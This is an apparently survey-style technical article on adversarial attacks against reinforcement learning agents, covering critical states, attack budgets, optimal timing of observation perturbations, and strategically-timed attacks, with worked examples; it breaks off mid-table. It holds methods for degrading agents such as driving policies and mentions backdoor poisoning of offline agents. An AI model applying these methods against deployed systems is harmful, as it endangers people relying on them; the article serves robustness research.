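# Critical States and Trajectory Weighting in Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents

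## Reinforcement learning agents, attacks on what they observe, and limits on the attacker

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by acting in an environment and collecting rewards. A standard test case is the video game Pong, where the agent moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. It wins a point when its opponent misses and loses one when it misses. An attacker who can slightly change the image the agent receives can get it to move the paddle the wrong way. If this happens as the ball arrives, the agent loses the point, but if the ball is still far away, the agent has time to move back. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) shows both cases in one stretch of play. A disturbance at time step 84 turned "up" into "down" and the agent missed the ball, while a disturbance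 at step 25 did not change the score.

A state like the one at step 84 is a critical state, meaning that a wrong action there changes the outcome of the episode much more than it would in most states. An attacker limited to a few disturbances has to find such states, and so does anyone who wants to protect the agent. Most methods for finding them give each state a number, called the state weight, that measures how important the state is.

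### The agent and the value of its actions

Researchers describe a task like Pong as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition rule $P(s'\mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of each next state, a reward $R(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the current state and action. In Pong, the state is the position and velocity of the ball and the paddles. The agent has to work these out from pictures, and a single frame does not show which way the ball is travelling, so Lin and colleagues gave their agents the last four frames. These frames are the agent's observation, which is strictly different from the state. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, a survey by Schott, Delas and colleagues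 (2024), distinguishes the two, but many papers on attacks write $s$ for both.

The policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the agent's rule of behaviour, the probability of each action in each state. Playing one episode produces a trajectory, which is the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. The return is the discounted sum of rewards along it, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the return the agent can expect from state $s$ onward if it follows $\pi$, and the action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return it can expect if it first takes action $a$ and follows $\pi$ after that. The difference between the two is the advantage of the action:

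$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s).$$

An example with invented numbers illustrates the connection with critical states. Suppose the ball is about to reach the paddle, moving up has an action value of 0.8, moving down has an action value of −1, and the agent moves up 95% of the time. Then $V = 0.95 \times 0.8 + 0.05 \times (-1) = 0.71$, and the advantage of moving down is −1.71. When the ball is at the far side, the action values might be 0.70 and 0.69, so a single mistake lowers the expected return by only 0.01.

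State occupancy is how often each state occurs, either under a policy or in a stored dataset. In Pong, the ball is in transit most of the time, and little depends on the action in those frames. A training procedure that averages over stored frames therefore draws mostly on them, which is one reason to weight states.

### Attacks on observations

The agent under attack is the victim. Unless stated otherwise its training is over and its policy stays fixed. In an observation attack, the attacker adds a small change $\delta_t$ to what the victim observes at step $t$:

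$$\tilde s_t = s_t + \delta_t, \quad \|\delta_t\| \le \varepsilon, \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot\mid \tilde s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot\mid s_t, a_t).$$

The victim chooses its action from the false observation $\tilde s_t$, but the environment transitions from the true state $s_t$. For example, changing where a ball appears in the observation does not change the ball's actual position.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave this setting its formal treatment. They allow the attacker to replace $s$ with any observation in a set $B(s)$, usually the close neighbours of $s$, and they show that the value a fixed victim keeps under the strongest such attacker satisfies

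$$\tilde V(s) = \min_{\tilde s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a\mid \tilde s)\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,\tilde V(s')\Big].$$

In each state, the attacker picks the observation that leads the victim to the worst actions, taking into account the damage from its later attacks. For a fixed victim, the attacker's problem is therefore a Markov decision process in which its actions are the false observations and its reward is the victim's loss. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) concludes that ordinary reinforcement learning can train a nearly optimal attacker. This attacker is allowed to disturb the victim's observation at every step.

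Schott and colleagues point out that an observation attack at one step affects the rest of the trajectory only if it changes the victim's decision at that step. So a useful attack has to change the action at a step where the action matters. An attacker who alters the environment itself, for instance by speeding up the ball in a game, does not need to change the victim's action. "Robust reinforcement learning" can refer to protection against either kind of attack, and *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) warns against confusing the two.

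Early attacks did not select which time steps to disturb. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) applied the fast gradient sign method, taken from image classification, to the frames that trained agents received. Lin and colleagues describe this as attacking at every time step. The method treats the victim's preferred action as the correct answer, computes the gradient of the classification loss $J$ with respect to the pixels, and shifts each pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss, so that $\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_s J)$. The paper tested it on four Atari games and three training algorithms. With pixel values from 0 to 1, $\varepsilon = 0.001$ cut the score by half or more in many cases, although a change that small disappears when the image is converted to ordinary 8-bit form. When the summed change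 over all pixels was limited instead, the best disturbance of one Pong frame added a fake ball below the real one.

### What the attacker knows, and what the attacks are for

A white-box attacker knows the victim's architecture and parameters and can compute gradients like the one above. A black-box attacker has no access to the victim's internals. Huang and colleagues tested two black-box versions in which the attacker trains its own agent on the same game, computes disturbances against that agent and uses them on the victim. The attacker knows the victim's training algorithm in the easier version but not in the harder one. Attacks were weaker when the attacker knew less, but even the harder version lowered scores considerably in most games. *Less is More* (Fan, Lei and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the attacker of a self-driving policy sees only the victim's observations and actions. The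 attacker's access also affects the search for critical states, since an attacker who cannot read the victim's action probabilities cannot use a score computed from them.

Few real attackers would have full white-box access. Researchers assume it because most of this work aims to test agents under worst-case conditions and train more robust ones, and because the "attacker" may represent a faulty sensor as well as a person. Zhang and colleagues found that simply adding perturbed observations to the training data made learning unstable in most environments or gave little protection against strong attacks. Timing may be part of the problem. Fan and colleagues note that the dangerous moments in an unprotected left turn are confined to the few seconds when the car crosses the junction, and they suggest that perturbed samples from the rest of the drive can interfere with training.

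### Four kinds of budget

The problem would be trivial if an attacker could show the victim anything at any time, so every study sets a perturbation budget. This term covers four different limits, and results obtained under one do not carry over to another.

The most common limit on the attacker is a cap on the size of each change, $\|\delta_t\| \le \varepsilon$, where the norm is usually the largest change to any single pixel or sensor reading. The cap is meant to keep the attack hard to notice, but *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that it does this rather poorly. In the paper's driving simulator, changes capped at 15/255 added visible noise to the camera image but left every pedestrian in place, and the best current defences can filter out such noise. The paper's attack drops the cap and uses an image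 generator to alter the scene, for example by removing a pedestrian. It lowered victims' rewards by more than half in various environments and defeated the defences tested.

Timing matters most directly when there is a limit on the number of attacked steps, written $\Gamma$. Fan and colleagues impose this limit together with a cap on the size of the disturbance. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that plan with a learned model of their environment, uses a cruder version in which the attacker disturbs every $n$-th frame. This limits the frequency of attacks but doesn't let the attacker choose when to attack, and in Pong most of the attacks would fall while the ball is in transit. Agents of this type also carry a memory from step to step. A disturbance that doesn't change the current action can still corrupt the memory and change a later action, so the rule that only a changed decision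 counts needs to be loosened for these agents.

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, limit the total change over an episode:

$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_t \|\delta_t\|_2^2} \le B.$$

The attacker may divide $B$ among the steps in any way. Spread equally over $k$ steps, the budget allows a change of size $B/\sqrt{k}$ at each, so an attacker who concentrates on 25 steps of a 10,000-step episode can make each change twenty times as large as one who attacks at every step. Kumar and colleagues give the example of an attacker in Pong that saves its budget for the moments when the ball is near the paddle. They use this limit to prove guarantees on the total reward, which hold even if some individual actions change, whereas a guarantee that requires every action to stay the same no longer applies once one action changes.

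The remaining kind of budget limits the share of training data the attacker may alter. The attacker acts before or during training, so the victim's policy is not fixed, and the attacker chooses which samples to alter instead of which moments to attack. In *CS-GBA*, Zhao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) study agents that learn from a stored dataset. Their attacker may alter at most 5% of the stored transitions (a transition is one step: state, action, reward and next state). The attacker aims to plant a backdoor, so that the agent behaves normally until a chosen pattern appears in its observations. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) uses a limited poisoning budget on decision-critical states, and its tests include a real TurtleBot3 robot.

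### When to attack and how to attack

Lin and colleagues wrote down the problem that underlies most work on timing. For an episode of $L$ steps, let $b_t$ be a switch that is 1 if the attacker disturbs step $t$ and 0 if it does not. The attacker solves

$$\min_{b_1,\dots,b_L,\;\delta_1,\dots,\delta_L} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{L} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tilde s_t = s_t + b_t\delta_t,\quad b_t\in\{0,1\},\quad \sum_{t=1}^{L} b_t \le \Gamma,$$

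with $\Gamma$ much smaller than $L$. An older version turns the problem round. According to *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Kos and Song in 2017 looked for the fewest attacks that do large damage, and many later papers looked for the greatest damage instead.

Each switch has two settings, so there are $2^L$ possible schedules, or about $10^{30}$ for a short episode of 100 steps. A budget of five attacks reduces this to about 79 million, which a computer could list, but the attacker would still have to find the best set of changes $\delta_t$ for each schedule. Each successful disturbance also alters the states that follow, so the attacker cannot judge the steps one at a time. Problems that combine yes-or-no choices with continuous quantities are called mixed-integer programs, and they are hard to solve in general.

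The usual solution is to decide when to attack separately from how to attack. Lin and colleagues choose when to attack by scoring how strongly the victim prefers its best action to its worst, then search for a small change that makes it take its least preferred action. On average over five Atari games, this did as much damage as attacking at every step while disturbing only 25% of the steps. Fan and colleagues also separate the two decisions, but they train an attacker to decide at each step whether to attack and which action to provoke. In most of their traffic settings, it caused collisions in over 90% of episodes within three attacks.

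The split has a drawback, because the two parts depend on each other. A state can be critical but still a bad target if no change within $\varepsilon$ makes the victim choose a wrong action. A method that decides when to attack only by how much is at stake will waste attacks on such states.

### Three uses of a state weight

Lin and colleagues use their weights as a switch at run time. The attacker disturbs the victim ($b_t = 1$) when the weight of $s_t$ reaches a threshold, and otherwise waits.

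A weight can also multiply a training loss. If $\ell(s)$ is the attacker's error in state $s$ and $d(s)$ is the occupancy of $s$ in the stored data, the attacker minimises

$$\sum_s d(s)\,h(s)\,\ell(s),$$

where $h(s)$ is the weight. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RAT*, learn $h$ alongside the attacker. Multiplying the loss by $h$ has the same effect as changing how often each state appears. Suppose 5% of the stored Pong frames show the ball at the paddle. Giving them a weight of 10, and all others a weight of 1, raises their share of the total to about a third. Here the weight decides how much each state counts while the attacker is being trained, and the finished attacker may well disturb every step. Defenders can use the same device, and *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022) puts a state weight into the loss that trains the victim.

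The weight can also set a bonus in the attacker's reward. In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025) study an attacker who acts in the same environment as the victim, as an opponent or another car, and cannot change the victim's observations directly. They label each state as critical or not. In critical states, the attacker's reward includes an extra term that is higher when a small shift in what the victim observes accompanies a large shift in what it does. As with the loss multiplier, the weight acts during training.

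Their experiments suggest that an attacker can identify critical states without gaining much from them. Forcing the victim to act at random in states labelled critical made it fail 20 to 32 percentage points more often than doing so in an equal number of randomly chosen states. Using the same kind of label as a training bonus raised attack success by only 3 to 8 points across six tasks and three attackers. The two figures measure different things, and forcing the victim's actions is a much stronger intervention than anything an opponent can do through its own actions in the game.

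## The exact value of one more attack

Choosing when to attack before choosing the disturbances makes the attacker's problem manageable, but it may miss the best attack. Measuring how much worse the resulting attack is requires computing the best one, which is possible in a small environment.

Let $W_k(s)$ be the lowest expected return that an attacker can force on the victim from state $s$ onward with $k$ attacks left. With none left the victim follows its own policy undisturbed, so $W_0(s) = V^\pi(s)$. With at least one left, the attacker compares two options and takes the lower:

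$$W_k(s) = \min\Big\{\underbrace{\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,Q_k(s,a)}_{\text{leave the victim alone}},\;\; \underbrace{\min_{\tilde s\in B(s)}\sum_a \pi(a\mid \tilde s)\,Q_{k-1}(s,a)}_{\text{attack now}}\Big\},$$

$$\text{where}\quad Q_k(s,a) = R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,W_k(s').$$

Each attack lowers $k$ by one, and otherwise $k$ stays the same. $W_k$ is zero after the episode ends, so we can compute it backwards from the last step. If the episode has a time limit, the state must include the time step. In an episode of at most $L$ steps, $W_L$ is the value that Zhang and colleagues derived for an attacker who can attack at every step.

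### Why the count belongs in the state

In the same state of the game, an attacker with one attack left may do best to act differently from an attacker with five left. The best move therefore depends on both the state and $k$, the number of attacks left. *Optimal Cost Constrained Adversarial Attacks For Multiple Agent Systems* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) similarly tracks the unspent budget alongside the state. In its simulation, two attackers mislead two agents about their positions on a circle of three locations. Each attacker has a budget of 10 units for five steps, and an attack uses between 1 and 3 units. The best attack cut the agents' total reward to about 51% of what they earned undisturbed, while randomly chosen attacks cut it to about 84%. If the budget refills at every step, the attacker doesn't need to track it, because nothing carries over.

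*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* uses a similar technique for an attacker that can act at several points within one time step. The attacker's state records the effects of its earlier attacks in that step.

The recursion also gives a rule for when to attack. If $\tilde s$ is the most harmful false observation available, attacking now is better than waiting when

$$\sum_a \big[\pi(a\mid s)-\pi(a\mid\tilde s)\big]\,Q_{k-1}(s,a) \;>\; \gamma\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[W_{k-1}(s')-W_k(s')\big].$$

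The left side is the damage from changing the victim's decision now, given that $k-1$ attacks will remain. The right side is what the attack would be worth if the attacker saved it. The best attacker therefore uses a threshold that changes with the state and with $k$, whereas Lin and colleagues apply a fixed one. In control theory, *Optimal control in the presence of an intelligent jammer with limited actions* solves a related game in which a jammer can interrupt a controller's communication with the machine it steers only a limited number of times. The jammer's best strategy is again a threshold policy at each step, although in that game the controller also adapts to the jammer.

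### A worked example

Take an invented environment with four states and no discounting. The victim starts in $s_1$, and every attack succeeds.

| State | Victim left alone | Victim under attack |
|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | earns 3, moves to $s_2$ | earns 0, moves to $s_2$ |
| $s_2$ | earns 0, moves to $s_3$ | earns 0, moves to $D$ |
| $s_3$ | earns 10, episode ends | earns 6, episode ends |
| $D$ | earns 10, episode ends | earns 0, episode ends |

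Working backwards from the two final states gives these values of $W_k$:

| Attacks left | $s_3$ | $D$ | $s_2$ | $s_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 13 |
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With one attack left in $s_2$, the attacker should wait and attack in $s_3$, which limits the victim to 6. Diverting the victim to $D$ would use up the attack and let the victim collect 10 there. With two attacks left, the attacker should divert the victim to $D$ and attack again there, which leaves the victim with nothing.

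Now suppose the attacker ranks the states on the undisturbed path by the loss from a single attack in each. The losses are 3 in $s_1$, 0 in $s_2$ and 4 in $s_3$. An attacker with two attacks would choose $s_3$ and $s_1$, and the victim would still earn 6. The best pair is $s_2$ and $D$, which holds the victim to 3 even though it leaves out $s_3$, the best single target. A single attack in $s_2$ causes no loss, and the victim never visits $D$ unless the attacker sends it there.

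Attacking $s_1$ always does 3 damage, but the later damage given up by using an attack there depends on how many attacks are left. It is 4 with one left, 6 with two and 0 with three, so $s_1$ is worth attacking only with three left. A state weight that depends on $s$ alone cannot express this and is at best right for one budget size.

The first attack takes 4 points from the victim, the second takes 6 more and the third takes 3. The increase from 4 to 6 matters for greedy selection, which picks the most damaging attack first and then repeatedly adds the one that does the most further damage. Greedy selection has a well-known guarantee of at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the greatest possible total damage, but only if adding an attack never reduces the damage and no attack adds more because another is already in place. Both conditions fail here. An attack in $D$ adds nothing by itself but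 adds 10 points of damage once the attacker has also chosen $s_2$. Adding $s_2$ to the pair $s_1$ and $s_3$ raises the victim's return from 6 to 10, because it sends the victim to $D$, where it earns 10 undisturbed.

The greedy pair still removes 7 of the 10 points that two attacks can remove, but this share depends on the rewards. If $s_3$ and $D$ each yielded 100 points, and an attack in $s_3$ still reduced the victim's return by only 4, the greedy pair would remove 7 points and the best pair would remove 100.

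### Why ranking by advantage is a first-order approximation

The one-step losses above are the advantages of the wrong actions with the sign reversed. An exact formula links advantages to the total damage. Write $\tilde\pi$ for the behaviour of the disturbed victim, $J$ for the expected return from the start, and $d^{\tilde\pi}$ for the discounted occupancy under $\tilde\pi$, scaled so that it sums to 1. The performance difference identity, which Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, prove for any two policies, is

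$$J(\tilde\pi)-J(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\tilde\pi},\;a\sim\tilde\pi}\big[A^\pi(s,a)\big].$$

To prove this, we start from the advantage of the action taken at step $t$, which on average equals $r_t+\gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1})-V^\pi(s_t)$. Summing these terms along the disturbed trajectory, with step $t$ discounted by $\gamma^t$, cancels every value except the first, which leaves the disturbed return minus $V^\pi(s_1)$. The teaching note *Performance Difference Lemma* points out that for a finite episode without discounting, the right side is a plain sum of expected advantages over the steps. In the example, under the attack on $s_2$ and $D$, the advantages along the path $s_1, s_2, D$ add up to $0+0-10=-10$, which matches the fall from 13 to 3.

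The advantages in this formula belong to the undisturbed victim, but the states come from the disturbed trajectory. An attacker who ranks states before attacking has only the undisturbed trajectory to go by. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), a standard method for training agents, makes the same substitution when it estimates the effect of a policy change. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* keeps the old policy's visiting frequencies, and the estimate then matches the true return only to first order. Kakade and Langford make this precise with a mixture that follows $\tilde\pi$ with probability $\alpha$ at each step and $\pi$ otherwise:

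$$J(\pi_\alpha)-J(\pi)=\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi},\;a\sim\tilde\pi}\big[A^\pi(s,a)\big]+O(\alpha^2).$$

If $\alpha$ is read as the chance that an attack succeeds, attacking $s_1$ and $s_3$ lowers the victim's return by $7\alpha$ on average. Attacking $s_2$ and $D$ lowers it by $10\alpha^2$, with no first-order term, because both attacks have to succeed. Ranking by advantage therefore selects the better pair when $\alpha$ is below 0.7 and the worse pair when it is above. This makes advantages a reasonable guide for weak or unreliable attacks, but a poorer one for attacks that nearly always succeed.

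In principle, adding higher-order terms can correct the estimate. *Taylor Expansion Policy Optimization* (2020) writes the return as an infinite series of such terms and notes that any truncated version becomes less accurate as the two policies diverge. Kakade and Langford bound the error of the first-order term, but for $\alpha=1$ and any $\gamma$ above one half, their bound does not guarantee that the change has the predicted sign.

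The identity has a second form, which *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) traces back to work by Howard in 1960. It averages over the undisturbed occupancy but uses the action values of the disturbed policy:

$$J(\tilde\pi)-J(\pi)=\sum_t\sum_s d_t^{\pi}(s)\sum_a\big[\tilde\pi(a\mid s)-\pi(a\mid s)\big]\,Q_t^{\tilde\pi}(s,a).$$

Both forms are exact, but they assign the damage to different states. For the attack on $s_2$ and $D$, the first form assigns all 10 points to $D$, where the victim loses them, and the second assigns all 10 to $s_2$, where the victim's path changes. So a state may have no single correct weight when attacks work together. Both forms also require information that the attacker can get only by working out what happens after an attack.

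### What timed attacks can and cannot achieve

*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) takes a different approach to the limits of timing. It treats each attack as a function from true states to false observations and sorts existing attacks into sets of such functions. The set $\mathcal H_1$ contains attacks that push the victim away from its preferred action at every step, without regard to where the new action leads. The set $\mathcal H_2$ contains the same attacks with a switch that can leave some states alone. In $\mathcal H_3$, the attacker chooses a target policy and alters the victim's observations so that the victim imitates it.

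The paper shows that in some environments neither $\mathcal H_1$ nor $\mathcal H_2$ contains the best attack on an optimally trained victim. Its example for $\mathcal H_1$ is a grid in which the best and worst routes both go right at a certain square. An attack at every step disturbs the victim at that square too, which keeps it from the worst outcome. A timed attack can skip that square, but when it does attack, the victim's own outputs determine which wrong action follows. For $\mathcal H_2$, the paper constructs a second grid in which that action does not lead to the worst state.

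These existence proofs use grids built to defeat a given set of attack algorithms, and they do not show how often the problem occurs. The paper classifies the attack by Lin and colleagues under $\mathcal H_2$, which is slightly unfair because that attack has a specific target, the victim's least preferred action. The objection still applies, because the victim's preferences need not reflect what an attacker could do later. In $s_2$ of the worked example, a victim trained without attacks has no reason to prefer $s_3$ to $D$.

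Attacks that consider consequences, but only one state at a time, have the same difficulty. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) tests three common heuristics in an environment with two states, where the attacker can shift the victim's action probabilities in one state by at most 0.2. Making the best action less likely, making the worst action more likely and changing the probabilities as much as possible all failed to produce the lowest return.

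Qiaoben and colleagues also prove that $\mathcal H_3$ contains every behaviour an attacker can produce with $\mathcal H_1$ or $\mathcal H_2$, given "an appropriate noise level" and set of target policies. The proof in effect assumes that the disturbances can produce any behaviour and that the attacker may choose any target, so the result may fail when $\varepsilon$ is small. It also sets no limit on the number of attacked steps, so it shows that a targeted attacker gains nothing from a switch when it can attack at every step. Under a budget $\Gamma$, timing matters as much as before.

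Their own attack first trains a "deceptive" policy $\pi^-$ to earn the lowest possible reward, then disturbs the victim at every step to bring its action probabilities close to those of $\pi^-$. The paper contrasts this with earlier targeted attacks, which evaluate actions with $Q^\pi$, as if the victim would act normally after the attack. The new attack uses $Q^{\pi^-}$, as if the victim would keep behaving as badly as possible. In the recursion, the first assumption corresponds to having no attacks left afterwards, and the second to having as many as the attacker wants. Neither assumption suits a budget between these extremes. In the example, an attacker using the first would overlook $s_2$ when two attacks remain. Under the second, the choice in $s_2$ has 6 points at stake, the most on the undisturbed path, so an attacker with a single attack would waste it there.

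A bound in the paper guarantees that the disturbed return is close to that of $\pi^-$ if the attacker finds a nearly worst policy and the victim imitates it closely in every state. The second condition will rarely hold if the attacker leaves most steps undisturbed. The bound is also loose, since one of its terms grows with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 10,000 for $\gamma=0.99$.

The experiments are better evidence for the deceptive policy than for the claim about timing. Against agents trained with DQN, a standard value-based algorithm, the attack cut the score in the Atari game Space Invaders from 509 to 0, while the best other attack left 79.5. Against agents trained with PPO, a policy-based algorithm, the difference between it and another attack was within the spread of the results (166 against 172). In four simulated robot tasks, it beat a trained attacker in three and lost in HalfCheetah.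 None of the comparisons includes a timed attack, so the claim about $\mathcal H_2$ rests on the constructed grid.

### How far exact computation reaches

The $2^L$ possible schedules suggest that finding the best one is hopeless, but the recursion never lists them. Schedules that reach the same state at the same step with the same number of attacks left share the rest of the calculation. Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, proved this for a more general problem, in which a planner chooses actions while an opponent may make the environment deviate from its normal behaviour at most $D$ times. Their exact method takes time proportional to

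$$T\,D\,|S|\,|A|\,(|S|+M),$$

where $T$ is the number of steps and $M$ is the work of finding the worst deviation in one state. Doubling the number of permitted deviations only doubles the work. For a fixed victim the planner's choice drops out, which leaves the attacker's recursion. Mannor and colleagues also let small deviations use up only part of the budget and solve that version approximately by dividing the budget into small units. The same approach would suit an attacker with a limit on total change.

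All this assumes that the opponent watches the episode and decides as it unfolds. Mannor and colleagues show that the planner's problem becomes NP-hard if the opponent must fix in advance which states will deviate, meaning that no known method solves every case in polynomial time. This result concerns a planner looking for a good policy, so it does not settle how hard the attacker's task is against a fixed victim.

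A closer parallel is *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez, 2021), which looks for the $k$ changes to the actions in a recorded episode, such as a course of therapy, that would have led to the best outcome. With a finite number of states, nearly the same recursion finds them in polynomial time. After a change, a victim under attack reacts to the new state, whereas in the paper's setting the recorded action stays in place unless it is one of the $k$ changes. *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) objects that the recorded action may make no sense once the path has diverged from the recorded one.

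With continuous states, the recursion has no finite table to fill in. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2023), in *Finding Counterfactually Optimal Action Sequences in Continuous State Spaces*, prove that choosing the best $k$ changes is then NP-hard, even with all randomness treated as known from the recorded episode. The result applies to at least some attacks, because attacking a victim that plays a fixed list of actions unless disturbed is the same problem with the rewards reversed, provided the attacker can force any action. Worst-case hardness need not rule out solving typical cases. Their search method, which finds the exact optimum when similar states evolve similarly, ran efficiently on intensive-care records.

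*Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) shortens the problem instead, by planning over a window of upcoming steps. Its attacker alters the victim's actions directly and optimises all the changes in the window together, under one shared budget. For a victim that plays from the screen, even a finite table is impractical, because there are far too many possible images to list.

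## Judging a state by the agent's own preferences and values

An attacker who cannot compute the value of every state can still run the victim's network on the current frame to get its action probabilities or action values. The attacker then uses a single number computed from these outputs to decide whether to disturb that step. According to Schott and colleagues, such a rule requires one forward pass of a network per step. The number is used only while the victim is running, not to train the attacker.

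### Origins in teaching and trust

The best-known score of this kind comes from research on teaching. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, studied a trained agent that helps a beginner learn the same task by suggesting actions, but may do so only a limited number of times. Their teacher measures the importance of a state by the gap between its best and worst action value:

$$I(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a).$$

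Torrey and Taylor credit the formula to Clouse, who had used it to estimate a learner's confidence. Their teacher gives advice when $I(s)$ reaches a threshold $t$, up to $n$ times. If the Q-values are correct and the agent otherwise always takes its best action, $I(s)$ is exactly the expected return lost by taking the worst action once in $s$. It leaves out the additional loss that further attacks could cause, which the exact recursion includes.

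In Pac-Man, the teacher could give advice 1,000 times, about half the steps in one well-played episode. Saving the advice for important states usually helped slightly more than giving it all at the start, although this comparison used the best of ten thresholds for each teacher. Students did better still when they announced their next action and the teacher stepped in only if it was wrong. An attacker wastes a disturbance that doesn't change the victim's action, much as a teacher wastes advice on a student who was already going to act correctly.

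Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, used similar scores to show people what a robot had learned. They call a state critical if the entropy of the policy is low there. Entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread over the actions, and it is zero when the policy always picks the same one. Their alternative definition uses action values, but subtracts the average value from the best one instead of the worst:

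$$\max_a Q(s,a)-\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a Q(s,a).$$

The expected loss from a random action is a suitable measure for someone worried about accidental mistakes, but an attacker who can choose the mistake would look at the gap to the worst action.

In the main user study, 60 people judged two driving policies with similar crash rates, one of which failed in some simple traffic situations. Participants who had seen ten critical states from each policy chose to take control from the weaker policy significantly more often, but those who had watched a minute of driving or a set of random states did not. Answers to direct questions about trust leaned the same way, but the difference was not significant. The study suggests that people can learn something about a policy from these states, but it did not measure how damaging a wrong action in them would be.

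### The strategically-timed attack

Lin and colleagues turned the idea into a rule for attackers, which they call the strategically-timed attack. For a victim whose network outputs action probabilities, the score is

$$c(s)=\max_a \pi(a\mid s)-\min_a \pi(a\mid s),$$

and the attacker disturbs step $t$ if $c(s_t)\ge\beta$. The reasoning is that a well-trained victim spreads its probability evenly when any action will do, so a strong preference suggests that the choice matters. A victim trained with DQN outputs Q-values instead. For these, Lin and colleagues first apply a softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into probabilities:

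$$c(s)=\max_a \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/T}}{\sum_{k} e^{Q(s,a_k)/T}}-\min_a \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/T}}{\sum_{k} e^{Q(s,a_k)/T}}.$$

The lower the temperature $T$, the more strongly differences in value affect the probabilities. The experiments used $T=1$.

Lin and colleagues used Carlini and Wagner's optimisation method for attacking image classifiers to push the victim towards its least preferred action. They stopped the search when the largest pixel change fell below 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1.

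They tested the attack on Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest, Qbert and Chopper Command, with victims trained by DQN and by A3C, a policy-based algorithm. They varied $\beta$ to change the share of steps attacked, and for each victim looked for the smallest share that did as much damage as attacking every step. These shares averaged 25%. DQN victims were more vulnerable than A3C victims in most of the games, though not in Pong.

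The 25% figure comes from trying many thresholds and picking one afterwards, so an attacker without test runs might do worse. The comparison with constant attack also doesn't show how much of the reduction in attacked steps is due to good timing. When a victim is already losing nearly every point, more attacks can barely lower its score, so attacking a random quarter of the steps might have done much of the same damage.

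### Comparisons with blind and random timing

*Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) compares two ways of timing a similar number of attacks on an A3C agent playing Pong. The first perturbs a frame only when the agent's own estimate of the state's value exceeds 1.4, on the grounds that the agent is then close to scoring. This led to about 120 attacks per episode and did much more damage than perturbing every tenth frame, which led to about 125. Some of the advantage may come from attacking consecutive frames, because frames with a high value tend to follow one another. A paddle that moves the wrong way for several frames in a row is harder to bring back than one that does so once every ten frames.

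A state's value also doesn't show how much the agent's next action matters. Once the ball has passed the opponent's paddle, the agent is certain to score and the value is high, but no action matters. When the ball is coming towards the agent's paddle, the value may be moderate even though the next few actions decide the point. The threshold of 1.4 worked in one game with one kind of victim, and it has no meaning in a game with a different reward scale.

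Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2019), in *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared a preference score with random timing for a much more restricted attacker. This attacker can intercept the frames and observe the victim's actions and rewards, but cannot inspect the victim or play the game. They argue that copying the victim's behaviour is not enough for a good timing score, because the copy learns from a single policy and is not trained on what other actions would have led to. The attacker therefore trains two other networks on recorded play. One predicts the next frame for any given action, and the other estimates the value of a frame from the rewards that followed similar frames.

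At each step, the attacker predicts the next frame for every possible action, estimates each frame's value, and uses these values in the softmax formula in place of the Q-values. The values exclude the immediate reward, so an action that earns points right away gets no credit for them. If the resulting score reaches $\beta$, the attacker perturbs the real frame using gradients from a network trained to imitate the victim.

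Over 30,000 time steps, this attack did clearly more damage than disturbing random steps with the same gradients, which is good evidence that timing matters. It did less damage than a version of the strategically-timed attack that used a substitute agent trained on the game itself. The substitute also supplied better gradients for the disturbances, so the difference is not due to timing alone. Inkawhich and colleagues attribute much of the shortfall to noisy value estimates.

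### How the temperature changes the ranking

The following example shows a weakness in the softmax formula. Suppose a victim has three actions, with Q-values of 10, 9.9 and 2 in one state and 5, 1 and 1 in another.

| | Q = (10, 9.9, 2) | Q = (5, 1, 1) |
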